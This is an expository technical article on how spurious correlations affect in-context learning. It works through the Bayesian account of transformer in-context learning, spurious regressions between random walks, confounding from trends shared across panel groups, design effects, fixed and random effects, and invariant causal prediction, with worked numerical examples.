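# Spurious correlates in in-context learning from grouped examples

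## What is learned in context, and when is a correlate spurious?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to infer a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The examples make up the context, and the new case to predict is the query. Suppose a user supplies four tissue samples, each with a cell-density reading and a verdict: 12, benign; 31, malignant; 8, benign; 27, malignant. The query is a fifth sample with a reading of 29. A model that answers "malignant" may have inferred from the four samples that high readings go with malignancy. Large language models do this with text. Tabular and time-series foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many datasets, do it with the rows of a new table or the past values of a new series.

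The same answer could also come from the model's weights. A model whose training text included pathology manuals may already associate dense cells with cancer, and could give the right verdict without using the four cases. Swapping the labels separates the two sources of knowledge. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, did this with a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that they had trained to name handwritten characters. Each prompt held two labelled characters and a query from one of the same two classes, and in the test prompts the researchers swapped the two labels. Early in training, the network mostly gave the new label, following the context. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it drifted back to the old pairing stored in its weights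 and used the context only to identify which labels were available.

Learning from context can fade, and it does not always generalize the way learning through the weights does. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared the two on the same new information and found that models sometimes generalized better when the information was in context than when they were finetuned on it. Much of the research on spurious features studies what models learn in their weights, and its results may not apply to what they learn in context.

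### Least squares, ridge regression and Bayes

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that ordinary least squares, which fits a line by minimizing squared errors, is in a sense an in-context learner, because it takes labelled examples and a query and returns a prediction. A transformer has to learn its procedure in training. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on prompts that each came from a different random linear function of 20 inputs. On functions not seen in training, its normalized squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, while least squares reaches zero after 20. Memorizing the training functions cannot explain this accuracy, because even the best match among the 32 million functions seen in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

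*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a trained transformer's predictions with those of several known methods. On noiseless data, the predictions closely matched least squares. On noisy data, they matched ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls the slopes towards zero. The best-fitting penalty was σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the slopes across training tasks. This is also the penalty that minimizes expected error. One-layer networks came nearest to a single step of gradient descent, and only deeper ones reached least squares. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that one transformer can choose between procedures, for instance by applying a heavier penalty when the context looks noisier.

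Pretraining draws a task at random, generates examples from it and penalizes the squared error of each prediction. For a given context, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the answers that all possible tasks would give, weighted by each task's probability given the examples. This average is the Bayesian posterior mean, with the distribution of pretraining tasks as the prior. When the tasks are linear and both slopes and noise are Gaussian, the posterior mean is exactly the ridge regression prediction, which becomes the least squares prediction as the noise goes to zero.

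*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026), the current version of this account, splits an in-context learner's error into two parts. The "Bayes gap" is the distance between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and it shrinks with more pretraining. Even the ideal predictor has some uncertainty about the task, called the "posterior variance", which only a longer context reduces. In the paper's experiment, a GPT-2-type transformer pretrained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks tracked the exact Bayesian error curve. After a few examples, its error was close to that of a predictor given the type of task in advance.

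A network does not always learn the prior that is optimal for its training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of distinct regression tasks in pretraining. With up to about 64 tasks, the network made predictions as if the training tasks were the only possible ones, and it did badly on new tasks. Past a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training brought it closer to ridge regression on every task, even though treating the training tasks as the only ones was still optimal for its training data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. In their account, memorizing many tasks is a complex solution, and training favours simpler ones for a while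 even when they are somewhat less accurate. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered a regression network's implied beliefs from its own generated continuations. On an out-of-distribution prompt, these beliefs matched neither a prior limited to the training tasks nor the general prior over all tasks. The researchers could not tell whether the mismatch came from the network or from their method.

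General-purpose language models fit the Bayesian description more loosely than networks trained for the purpose. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found that small open models update in a roughly Bayesian way but give older evidence too little weight. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, report that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update without reasoning first. They also report that recent reasoning models compute the correct posterior in problems with an exact solution and, with code, approximate it well in harder ones.

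### Related examples, confounders and shift

Nearly all of this theory assumes that, given the task, the examples are drawn independently and labelled by the same mechanism that governs the query. *Entangled by Design* (2026) identifies this assumption as the weak point, because an otherwise near-optimal learner relies on the wrong signal if an unmeasured common cause contaminates the context.

Real contexts often consist of groups of examples that share a source, such as a hospital, a machine or a period. Some robustness papers, including *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), instead use "group" for a label-feature combination such as "tumour, with watermark". A shared source affects every example in its group. Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, is a standard example. *Towards Fast and Disentangled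 Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a deliberately skewed version in which the hospital largely predicts whether an image contains a tumour, and a model trained on this version learns each hospital's staining instead of the tissue.

Examples can also share a trend in time. Two quantities that both grow over a decade will correlate even if nothing connects them, and econometricians call the apparent relation a spurious regression. A third kind of related examples is near-duplicates, such as the same patient entered twice or one question reworded ten times. Averaging k independent noisy readings cuts the error variance from σ² to σ²/k, but averaging k copies of one reading leaves it at σ². A learner that assumes independence will count the copies as new evidence and become too sure of whatever features that one case happened to have. Deleting the copies solves this problem,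 but it doesn't remove correlations that come from a hospital's habits or a shared trend.

In the skewed Camelyon17 data, the hospital is a confounder, a variable that influences both a feature (the stain) and the outcome (here, through how the researchers assembled the images). The stain is a spurious correlate because it predicts the outcome in this data, but changing it, say by restaining a slide, would not change the outcome. "Spurious" means that the feature has no causal effect on the outcome, so a spurious correlate can still be an excellent predictor. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb among the spurious features that trained models have exploited.

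Problems arise under shift, when later cases come from a different distribution than the context or training data. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives an example from software agents. During training, a formatting cue accompanied factual questions, which usually call for a web search. When the researchers added the same cue to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web even though the task required running code.

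### A slope without an effect

A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Let the outcome be

Y = βX + γZ + e,

where X is a recorded feature, Z is a confounder missing from the record, and e is noise unrelated to either. A least-squares fit of Y on X alone has a slope that tends, as examples accumulate, to Cov(X,Y)/Var(X). Substituting the equation for Y gives Cov(X,Y) = βVar(X) + γCov(X,Z), since the noise contributes nothing. Dividing by Var(X), the slope tends to

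β + γCov(X,Z)/Var(X).

This is the omitted-variable formula. The second term is the bias, and it disappears only if Z has no effect on Y or no correlation with X. The bias does not depend on the number of examples, so a longer context from the same source makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty converges to the same biased value, because the penalty matters less relative to the data as examples are added.

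Suppose that, for patients in a hospital, Z is how ill a patient is, Y is how long recovery takes and X is how many tests the doctors order, all measured as differences from the average. Sicker patients take longer to recover and get more tests, but the tests don't affect recovery time. In suitable units, Y = Z and X = Z + u, where u is the arbitrary part of the doctors' ordering, and Z and u are independent with variance 1. Then β = 0, γ = 1, Cov(X,Z) = 1 and Var(X) = 2, so the fitted slope is 0.5 even though X has no effect on Y.

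The slope is useful for new patients at this hospital. The prediction 0.5X misses by 0.5Z − 0.5u, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Ignoring X and always predicting the average would give an error of 1.0. At a hospital that orders tests by lottery, with the same spread as before, X still has variance 2 but is no longer linked to Z. The old rule's error rises to 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 there, while ignoring X still gives an error of 1.0.

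Relying on X is thus rational as long as the query comes from the same source as the context, and it can remain rational when the source is uncertain. If a fraction π of queries comes from the lottery hospital, the expected error of a slope b is 1 − 2(1 − π)b + 2b². The best slope is (1 − π)/2, which falls from 0.5 to zero as π rises from 0 to 1. Even the unadjusted slope of 0.5 has a lower expected error than ignoring X as long as fewer than half of the queries come from the lottery hospital. An in-context learner that uses a spurious correlate may therefore be doing what its pretraining rewarded, if the queries in pretraining always came from the same source as the examples.

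A shift can also reverse the link, which is worse. If the second hospital gave the most tests to its healthiest patients, so that X = −Z + u, the error would be 2.5. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar simulated classification task, in which shape determines the label and colour only tends to agree with it. As the agreement between colour and label rose to 98% in training, an ordinary classifier's training accuracy approached 99%, but its accuracy fell to 14% on test data that reversed the association. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout. These classifiers learned through their weights, but the same arithmetic applies to a fit made in context.

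Existing robustness results offer little reassurance here because they mostly concern a different kind of shift. Garg and colleagues found that their transformer performed well when the query lay in a different region from the examples, and Wakayama and Suzuki prove that a change in the distribution of inputs enlarges only the Bayes gap, by an amount that depends on how far the inputs have moved. In both cases the rule linking input to outcome stays fixed, whereas in the hospital example it changes. If Z and u are Gaussian, the distribution of X at the lottery hospital is identical to the old one, so the error has tripled without any shift in the inputs.

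### Three questions to keep apart

The first question about any in-context learner is whether the context contains the information needed to tell a cause from a correlate. In the hospital example it does not. Suppose that in another hospital tests really do lengthen recovery, with Y = 0.5X + v, where X has variance 2 and v is an independent disturbance of variance 0.5. If all the variables are Gaussian, the two hospitals produce the same joint distribution of X and Y, so a learner cannot tell them apart from records of X and Y, however many it sees. The difference appears only when someone sets X by lottery. The error of the rule 0.5X then stays at 0.5 where tests have an effect and rises to 1.5 where they do not. To tell the hospitals apart, the learner needs something more, such as a record of Z, a second group in which doctors order tests differently, or prior knowledge of what medical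 tests do.

Even if the context contains the information, the learner may still fail to use it because of its prior. A network pretrained only on tasks without confounders has in effect assigned the confounded hospital a probability of zero, and evidence in the context will not easily change that. Accurate Bayesian updating does not guarantee that the learner will use the information either. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that even if a model matches Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, this does not explain where any causal understanding would come from.

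A learner's error after a shift depends on the shift as much as on the learner. The same slope of 0.5 gives an error of 0.5 if the link between tests and illness holds, 1.5 if it vanishes and 2.5 if it reverses. Evaluating learners on queries from the original source does not measure this error and can even mislead, because it would favour the learner that relies on the number of tests, with an error of 0.5, over one that correctly recognized the number as spurious and ignored it, with an error of 1.0.

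## Why do unrelated series look related, and do more groups help?

In the hospital example, the severity of illness linked the number of tests to recovery time. Measurements taken over time can correlate strongly without any such link, because each value tends to stay close to the one before it. The simplest series of this kind is a random walk, which adds an independent random step to its previous value in each period:

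X_t = X_{t−1} + a_t.

Nothing pulls the walk back towards an average level, so every step remains in all later values. If the steps have variance 1 and the walk starts at zero, X_t has variance t. A walk of 50 periods usually consists of a few long swings, and two unrelated walks can look closely related if they share just one or two of them. The statistician Udny Yule called this "nonsense correlation" in 1926.

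### Random walks and false significance

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how badly ordinary significance tests handle such series. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, regressed one walk in each pair on the other by least squares, and computed the t-statistic, the slope divided by its estimated standard error. If the values within each series had been independent, the absolute t-statistic would have averaged about 0.8 and exceeded 2, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, in about one run in 20. In their runs it averaged 4.5 and exceeded 2 about three-quarters of the time. They estimated that the threshold should have been 11.2 instead of 2.

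In a larger experiment, they used one to five unrelated predictors and ran the regressions on both the levels and the changes from one period to the next.

| Unrelated predictors | False rejections, levels | Average adjusted R², levels | False rejections, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

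With five irrelevant predictors, the regression explained more than half of the variance on average. Granger and Newbold also give a real example, a regression of British consumption on autonomous expenditure and the money stock for 1947–1962. Its adjusted R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

A longer record makes the problem worse. Phillips (1985) proved in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* that the t-statistic for independent random walks grows without limit as the series get longer. A rough calculation shows why. After T steps, a walk is typically about √T from its start. The sum of squares of X and the sum of cross-products of X and Y each add up T terms of size about T, so both grow like T². The slope is the ratio of these sums, so it stays random and does not settle at zero as T grows. The residuals also wander, with a variance that grows like T, so the usual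 formula gives a standard error of about √T/T, or 1/√T. The t-statistic is the slope divided by this standard error, so it grows like √T, and four times as much data doubles its typical size.

Series that are persistent but eventually return to their mean cause a milder version of the problem. According to *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023), the correlation between two independent series of this type settles around zero and is approximately normal in long samples. But the standard error is still too small. *On the Impact of Serial Dependence on Penalized Regression Methods* (2022) reports that least squares finds a false relation about half the time when each value carries over 90% of the previous one. Methods that explicitly model this persistence solved the problem.

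A more flexible measure of association does not help with random walks, which matters because neural networks can fit nonlinear relations. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, studied distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero only if two variables are independent. It averaged 0.500 between independent walks of 5,000 steps and exceeded 0.3 in 82% of pairs, but it averaged 0.025 between the steps of the same walks. Shuffling one series to estimate how much association arises by chance does not work either, because shuffling destroys the persistence that produced the association. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, found that using ranks instead of values reduces the spread of the correlations but does not make them converge to zero. With 2,000 observations, Spearman's rank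 correlation between independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.47, but any value above 0.044 counts as significant in the usual test.

### Differencing and cointegration

Granger and Newbold recommended differencing, which means replacing each value with its change since the previous period. The change in a random walk is its latest step, and the steps are independent, so ordinary tests work again, as the last column of the table shows. Granger and Newbold did not think differencing would always work. When they added independent noise to each walk, tests on the changes still gave false rejections in 7% to 13% of runs.

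Differencing also discards information when the levels really are related. For example, if the price of wheat follows a random walk in each of two ports, but traders ship grain whenever the gap between the prices widens, the gap stays within limits while the prices themselves drift. Econometricians call such series cointegrated, which means that some linear combination of them is stationary, with a stable mean and variance. A regression between cointegrated levels is not spurious. With T observations, the error in its slope shrinks like 1/T instead of the usual 1/√T, because the long swings in one series make its relationship to the other easier to estimate. An analyst can distinguish the two situations by checking the residuals, which keep returning to zero if the series are cointegrated and wander off if the regression is spurious.

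Cointegration is evidence against coincidence, but it does not show that one series affects the other. The wheat prices at the two ports may both follow the world price, in which case a local tax that raised one would not change the other. Each price would still be a spurious correlate of the other, in the sense used here.

Some of these regressions may also be worth keeping. Phillips argued in *Spurious Regression Unmasked* that trending series can have valid regression representations even when they are statistically independent. A fit between two walks may describe the observed data well, but it gives no reason to expect the same slope in another pair of walks. An in-context learner often has to apply what it learned from the groups in its context to a new group.

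### Trends and breaks

The same error can arise without a random walk. A trend-stationary series fluctuates around a fixed line, as in Y_t = μ + βt + u_t, and two such series correlate because each correlates with time. Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, simulated pairs in which both series rose by 0.2 per period, with independent noise of variance 1. With only 50 observations, least squares found a significant relation in every one of 10,000 runs. Adding time as a predictor reduced the rate to 5%. When the noise was persistent, they also had to model the persistence.

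A structural break, a point at which a series or a relation changes, can also make unrelated series look related. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and its diagnostic coding system in the same month, and each change shifts one column of its records. Each column has independent noise of variance 1 and jumps by 2 halfway through the record. The jumps add 2² × ¼ = 1 to the variance of each column and to the covariance between them. The fitted slope therefore tends to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, although the slope within each half of the record is zero. Doubling the length of the record, with the jump still in the middle, doesn't change this limit but makes the estimate look more precise.

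Unrelated series can look related even when their breaks come at different times. If X jumps after a fifth of the record and Y jumps halfway through, the covariance is 0.4, the variance of X is 1.64, and the slope is still 0.24. Wu and colleagues placed breaks at these two points in trending series and found false relations in nearly all runs. Adding terms for the trend and the breaks brought the rate of false relations back to about 5%, but they assumed that the analyst knew where the breaks were. A learner given only the raw records would have to find the breaks first.

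### Pooling independent groups

A single pair of series gives us no way to average out a chance resemblance. Economists often have many pairs, because they observe the same two quantities over the same periods in many units, such as countries or firms. They call such data a panel. Each unit is a group in the sense used here, and pooling means fitting one slope to all the groups at once.

Kao (1996), in *Spurious Regression and Residual-Based Tests for Cointegration in Panel Data*, the draft of an article published in 1999, worked out what happens when every unit contains two unrelated random walks and the units are independent of one another. The regression subtracts each unit's own average over time and then pools. The slope is the average cross-product across units divided by the average sum of squares. If all steps have variance 1 and both quantities are divided by T², then in long series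 a unit's cross-product has mean 0 and variance 1/90, while its sum of squares has mean 1/6. With N units, the slope is therefore centred on zero with a variance of about

(1/90) / (1/6)² / N = 0.4/N.

Its standard deviation is 0.2 with 10 units and 0.02 with 1,000. By chance, the two walks move together in some units and in opposite directions in others, and these movements cancel out. So more groups help, as long as they are independent.

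The conventional t-statistic remains misleading because its formula treats all N × T observations as independent. The formula gives a standard error of about 1/√(NT), but the slope's real standard deviation is √(0.4/N). The real standard deviation is therefore about √(0.4T) times the standard error, however many units there are. With 30 periods, the t-statistic has a standard deviation of about 3.5 instead of 1, so it should fall outside ±1.96 about 57% of the time. Kao's simulations gave 57% for 30 units over 30 periods and 66% for 50 units over 50 periods, and changing the number of units alone had little effect. An analyst who pools many independent units will get a slope close to zero but may still conclude that it differs from zero. Computing the standard error from the variation between units avoids this mistake.

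Phillips and Moon (1999), in *Linear Regression Limit Theory for Nonstationary Panel Data*, gave a more general account of what a pooled slope estimates. Even if no unit has a cointegrated pair, the panel can have a "long-run average relation", a slope computed from the average covariance of the units' long-run movements. This slope is zero for unrelated random walks, but not if a confounder inside each unit makes the steps of x and y move together. Kao shows that the pooled estimate then converges to the ratio of the steps' long-run covariance to the variance of x's steps. Adding more groups therefore averages out chance associations, but it makes the estimate of a confounded association more precise without removing the confounding.

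These results also depend on the units being independent of one another. According to *Spurious Regression in Nonstationary Panels time Series with Cross-Member Cointegration*, this independence smooths out each unit's persistence, and the usual normal distribution of the estimates depends critically on the units not being cointegrated with each other.

### A trend that all groups share

Suppose now that one random walk, F_t, moves every unit. It could be the business cycle, or a slow change in how all hospitals record their cases. For unit i in period t, let

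x_it = F_t + a_it and y_it = λF_t + b_it,

where F, a and b are independent random walks that start at zero, with steps of variance 1. Each unit has its own a and b, but F is the same for all of them. The number λ is the strength with which the common trend moves y. Changing x in one unit would do nothing to y, so x is a spurious correlate and F is the confounder.

For simplicity, fit the pooled slope without an intercept, as Σx_it·y_it / Σx_it², summing over all units and periods. In any one period, the average of x_it·y_it across many units tends to λF_t², because every term that contains a_it or b_it averages to zero. The average of x_it² tends to F_t² + t, because a_it has variance t. Adding up the periods, the slope tends to

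λΣF_t² / (ΣF_t² + Σt).

The number of units does not appear in this expression. If the common trend takes the values 1, 0, 1, 2 over four periods and λ = 1, then ΣF_t² = 6 and Σt = 10, so the slope is 6/16 = 0.375. If the trend rises steadily through 1, 2, 3, 4, the slope is 30/40 = 0.75. The true effect is zero in both cases, and adding units would not bring either slope closer to zero. A longer record does not help either, since both sums grow like T² and their ratio still depends on the path F took. F_t² averages t, so the slope is often around λ/2.

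The term Σt comes from the units drifting apart. Ng and Gospodinov (2026), in *Cross-Section Estimation of Long-Run Relations Using Time-Compressed Data*, call this "fanning out" and show it in the income per head of 44 countries, whose spread grew from 1950 until about 2000. This drift is useful because it gives each unit its own history to learn from. They found that the long-run relation between consumption and income across these countries is reasonably well determined, while the relation between growth and temperature across 48 American states is fragile, partly because state temperatures hardly drift apart.

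Differencing, the standard remedy for random walks, removes the persistence but leaves the shared shocks from the common trend F. The change in x is f_t, the step of F, plus the unit's own step, and the change in y is λf_t plus another step. The pooled slope on changes tends to λΣf_t² / (Σf_t² + T), which approaches λ/2 as the record gets longer. Subtracting each unit's own average over time also fails to remove the trend, because F moves within every unit's record.

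The remedy is to subtract each period's average across units. The average of x in period t is F_t plus the average of the a's, so the subtraction removes F_t and leaves only the units' own movements. Those movements are unrelated, so the slope tends to zero as the number of units grows. This works only if the learner knows which examples belong to the same period and sees several units in each period.

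It also requires the trend to move every unit by the same amount. Let unit i respond to F with strength τ_i in x and λ_i in y. After subtracting the period averages, the slope tends to

Cov(τ,λ)ΣF_t² / (Var(τ)ΣF_t² + Σt),

where the covariance and variance are taken across units. If large firms respond more strongly to the business cycle than small ones in both sales and hiring, the covariance is positive and a spurious slope remains. Banerjee and Carrion-i-Silvestre (2011), in *Testing for Panel Cointegration using Common Correlated Effects Estimators*, control for the period averages by a more flexible method, which includes them as predictors so that units can respond to them differently. They show that it recovers the long-run average relation consistently. Kapetanios, Pesaran and Yamagata (2009), in *Panels with Nonstationary Multifactor Error Structures*, had extended this method to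 common factors that are random walks.

Bai, Kao and Ng (2008), in *Panel Cointegration with Global Stochastic Trends*, study the general model y_it = βx_it + λ_iF_t + u_it, where F is an unobserved random walk that also enters x, with coefficient τ_i. In one of their examples, firms in an industry choose capital and labour while productivity drifts for all of them together, so a regression of output on inputs partly picks up the drift. They show that the error in the pooled slope includes the average of τ_iλ_i times ΣF_t², divided by the average sum of squares of x. With β = 0 and every τ_i equal to 1, this is the expression derived above.

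Their setting is more favourable than the example in one respect, because the leftover term u_it is stationary. This means y, x and F are cointegrated, and anyone who knew F could estimate β very precisely. They therefore estimate β and F together. Their procedure starts from a provisional slope, extracts the movement that the units' residuals share, removes it, re-estimates the slope and repeats until the estimates stop changing. After a correction for the remaining bias, the estimates converge on the true slope and ordinary tests apply. In the example above, b_it is a random walk, so no such cointegration exists, and even a learner that knew F exactly would still need many units.

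### How many examples is a grouped context worth?

Grouping reduces the information in a context even when there is no trend. If the outcomes of m examples from one hospital have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, their sum has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent examples. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of examples by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would estimate the mean equally precisely.

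In a context of eight groups with 64 examples each and a within-group correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.3 = 19.9, so the 512 examples give about as much information about the mean as 26 independent ones. Enlarging the groups adds almost nothing, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 8/0.3, or about 27. Spreading the same 512 examples over 64 groups of eight raises the effective size to about 165. If the correlation were 1, the examples in each group would be copies, and the original eight groups would have an effective size of eight.

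The loss is smaller for a slope if the feature varies within groups. For groups of equal size, the factor is approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ_xρ_e, where ρ_x and ρ_e are the within-group correlations of the feature and of the errors. If both are 0.3, the 512 examples are about as informative as 77 independent ones. A feature that is constant within each hospital, such as scanner brand, has ρ_x = 1, so the loss is not reduced.

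Persistence over time has a similar effect. Granger and Newbold quote a formula for the variance of the correlation between two independent series: (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²)/T, where T is the length of each series and φ is the fraction of each value that carries over to the next. With 20 observations and φ = 0.9, the variance is about 0.48. T independent pairs would give a variance of about 1/T, so the correlation varies roughly as much as it would with only two independent pairs.

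The design effect assumes that the groups are independent, and a common trend breaks this assumption. Basak and Das (2018), in *Understanding Cross-sectional Dependence in Panel Data*, classify dependence by how fast the largest eigenvalue of the errors' covariance matrix grows with the number of units, N. For one group of equally correlated errors with variance 1, this eigenvalue is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The eigenvalue stays bounded if new data arrive as new groups of limited size, and the dependence is then weak. If a fixed number of groups get larger, or a common factor moves all units, it grows in proportion to N, which they call strong dependence. A context with thousands of rows from eight hospitals is thus closer to the case of a common trend than to many independent cases.

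### Predictions for a learner that pools

The econometric results are about least squares rather than transformers, but they imply how an in-context learner should behave if it treats every example as an independent draw from one relation, as the regression-trained networks described earlier were trained to do. The claims below are therefore predictions rather than findings.

One can measure such a learner's implied slope by changing x in the query and recording how far the prediction moves. If the context holds unrelated random walks from N independent groups, the slope should centre on zero, with a spread that shrinks like 1/√N. If the groups share a trend, the slope should stay near λΣF_t² / (ΣF_t² + Σt) however many groups the context contains, and should vary between contexts with the path of the trend. Subtracting each period's average from the context should bring the slope close to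 zero. A learner whose slope is already near zero without this subtraction would be doing something other than pooling, and it could do so reliably only if the context shows which examples share a period.

A pooling learner should also be overconfident. Adding examples to the same eight groups should narrow its stated uncertainty as if each example were new evidence, but its accuracy should hardly improve. Adding new groups should improve both its stated uncertainty and its accuracy.

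Pretraining on tasks with shared trends could change these predictions, because the learner's prior would then include hidden trends. The best response would depend on whether the trend affects the queried unit. If it does, x carries information about F_t, and a learner that used x would predict better than one that ignored it. If it doesn't, x and y are independent walks, and predicting y from x with slope s adds s²t to the expected squared error in period t, so the added error grows as the series gets longer.

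## How can differences between groups reveal a stable relation?

A learner that pools its examples ignores which group each one came from. If the context identifies the groups, the learner can instead compare each example only with others from the same group. Econometricians call this a fixed-effects regression, because it gives every group its own constant. To fit one, an analyst subtracts each group's average X and Y from that group's values, then fits a single slope to what remains across all groups.

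### Comparing cases within a group

Suppose two sites supply the same number of examples. X and Y both average 1 at the first site and 3 at the second. Within each site, X has variance 1 and no relation to Y. The site averages lie 1 below and 1 above the overall average of 2, which adds 1 to the variance of X and 1 to its covariance with Y. The slope of Y on X is therefore 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 in the pooled data, but 0 within each site.

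Pooling can even reverse the sign of the slope. If the slope within each site were −0.5, the pooled slope would be (−0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25. This is Simpson's paradox. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that outcome data alone cannot resolve it. The analyst needs side information that distinguishes the groups.

Fixed effects remove only part of the confounding. For case i in group j, let

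y_ij = βx_ij + γz_ij + α_j + e_ij,

where α_j collects everything about the group that is the same for all its cases, and z_ij is an unrecorded confounder that varies from case to case. Subtracting the group averages eliminates α_j but leaves the variation of z within the group. The slope then tends to

β + γCov_w(x,z)/Var_w(x),

where the subscript w means that the covariance and variance are taken within groups. This is the omitted-variable formula again. In the earlier example of medical tests, severity of illness varied between patients of the same hospital, so subtracting the hospital's averages would leave the spurious slope at 0.5. Fixed effects also say nothing about a feature that never varies within a group, such as a hospital's scanner brand.

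Random effects are a compromise between pooling and fixed effects. Yao and colleagues write the model as y = Xβ + Zu + ε, where β holds the coefficients that all groups share, Z records which group each case belongs to, and u holds the groups' own deviations, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Because the deviations come from one distribution, each group's estimate borrows from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. With m cases per group, a group's constant gets a weight of 1 − ψ on its own data and ψ on the overall average, where

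ψ = σ_e²/(σ_e² + mσ_u²),

σ_e² is the variance within groups and σ_u² the variance between their constants. If the two variances are equal and each group has nine cases, ψ is 0.1.

The same ψ determines how much the slope depends on comparisons between groups. In the two-site example, the random-effects slope is ψ/(1 + ψ), or 0.09 when ψ is 0.1. This is between the fixed-effects slope of 0 and the pooled slope of 0.5, and it approaches 0 as the sites get larger. The remaining bias arises because random effects assume that a group's constant is unrelated to its values of X, but here the site with the higher constant also has the higher X. When the assumption holds, random effects are more precise than fixed effects and can also make predictions for a new group. A network pretrained on tasks that satisfy the assumption should learn partial pooling, and would then be biased in the same way on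 tasks that violate it.

### Stability as evidence of cause

Both methods, in these simple forms, assume that the slope is the same in every group. A learner with several groups can test that assumption, and the result is evidence about whether X affects Y. If it does, their relation should hold when the process that produces X changes, whereas a relation due to a confounder will often change.

Econometricians had this idea long before machine learning researchers did. Trygve Haavelmo, in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), called a relation autonomous if it still holds when other parts of the system change. His example of a relation that lacks autonomy was the one between a car's throttle and its top speed on a flat, dry road. A driver could measure this relation very accurately, but it would no longer hold after a change to any working part of the car. The physical laws that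 govern the engine would still apply.

Robert Lucas applied the point to economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People act on what they expect, and their expectations depend on policy, so a slope estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose workers demand a wage rise equal to the inflation they expect next year, and next year's inflation is ρ times this year's plus an unpredictable shock. A regression of wage rises on current inflation then has slope ρ. If the central bank changes its policy and ρ falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the slope also falls from 0.9 to 0.3, even though the workers still follow the same rule.

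*Exogeneity* (Engle, Hendry and Richard, 1983) gives a formal condition, super-exogeneity, for a regression to be safe from this critique. A feature X is weakly exogenous if an analyst can estimate the parameters of interest from the distribution of Y given X, without modelling how X arises. It is super-exogenous if those parameters also stay the same when an intervention changes the distribution of X. In the wage example, current inflation is not super-exogenous. It would be if workers demanded this year's inflation rate, because the slope would then be 1 under either policy. Checking for super-exogeneity requires data from before and after a change in how X arises, so each policy period serves as a group.

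### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned stability into a method for finding causes when nobody knows which features they are. They assume that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every group, with noise that has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of those causes. The features themselves may have any distribution. The procedure has three steps:

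1. Take a subset of the features, starting with the empty one, and regress the outcome on it.
2. Test whether the slopes and the residuals are alike in all groups, and reject the subset if they are not. Repeat this for every subset.
3. Report only the features that appear in every accepted subset.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for the second step. One fits the regression on all but one group and checks whether its errors on the remaining group are larger than expected by chance. The other, which is faster, fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals across groups.

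For example, let Y be a patient's days in hospital, A the severity of illness on admission, and B the size of the patient's file, all in suitable units and measured from their averages. Severity lengthens the stay, so Y = A + e, where e has variance 1. A longer stay produces a thicker file, so B = Y + n, where n is clerical noise. At the first hospital A has variance 1 and n has variance 0.5. The second hospital has more varied patients and erratic record-keeping, so the variances are 3 and 16. With enough data, the tests give these results:

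| Features used | First hospital | Second hospital | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 2 | residual variance 4 | rejected |
| A | slope 1.0, residual variance 1 | slope 1.0, residual variance 1 | accepted |
| B | slope 0.8 | slope 0.2 | rejected |
| A and B | slopes 0.33 and 0.67 | slopes 0.94 and 0.06 | rejected |

Only A survives, which is correct, since adding pages to a file would not keep anyone in hospital.

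The last row shows why an ordinary learner would use B anyway. At the first hospital, the best rule using both features has a mean squared error of 0.33, compared with 1 for severity alone. At the second hospital, the same rule has an error of 7.2, while severity alone still has an error of 1. As with the medical tests earlier, whether to use B depends on where the query comes from, which is the argument for adapting to each group.

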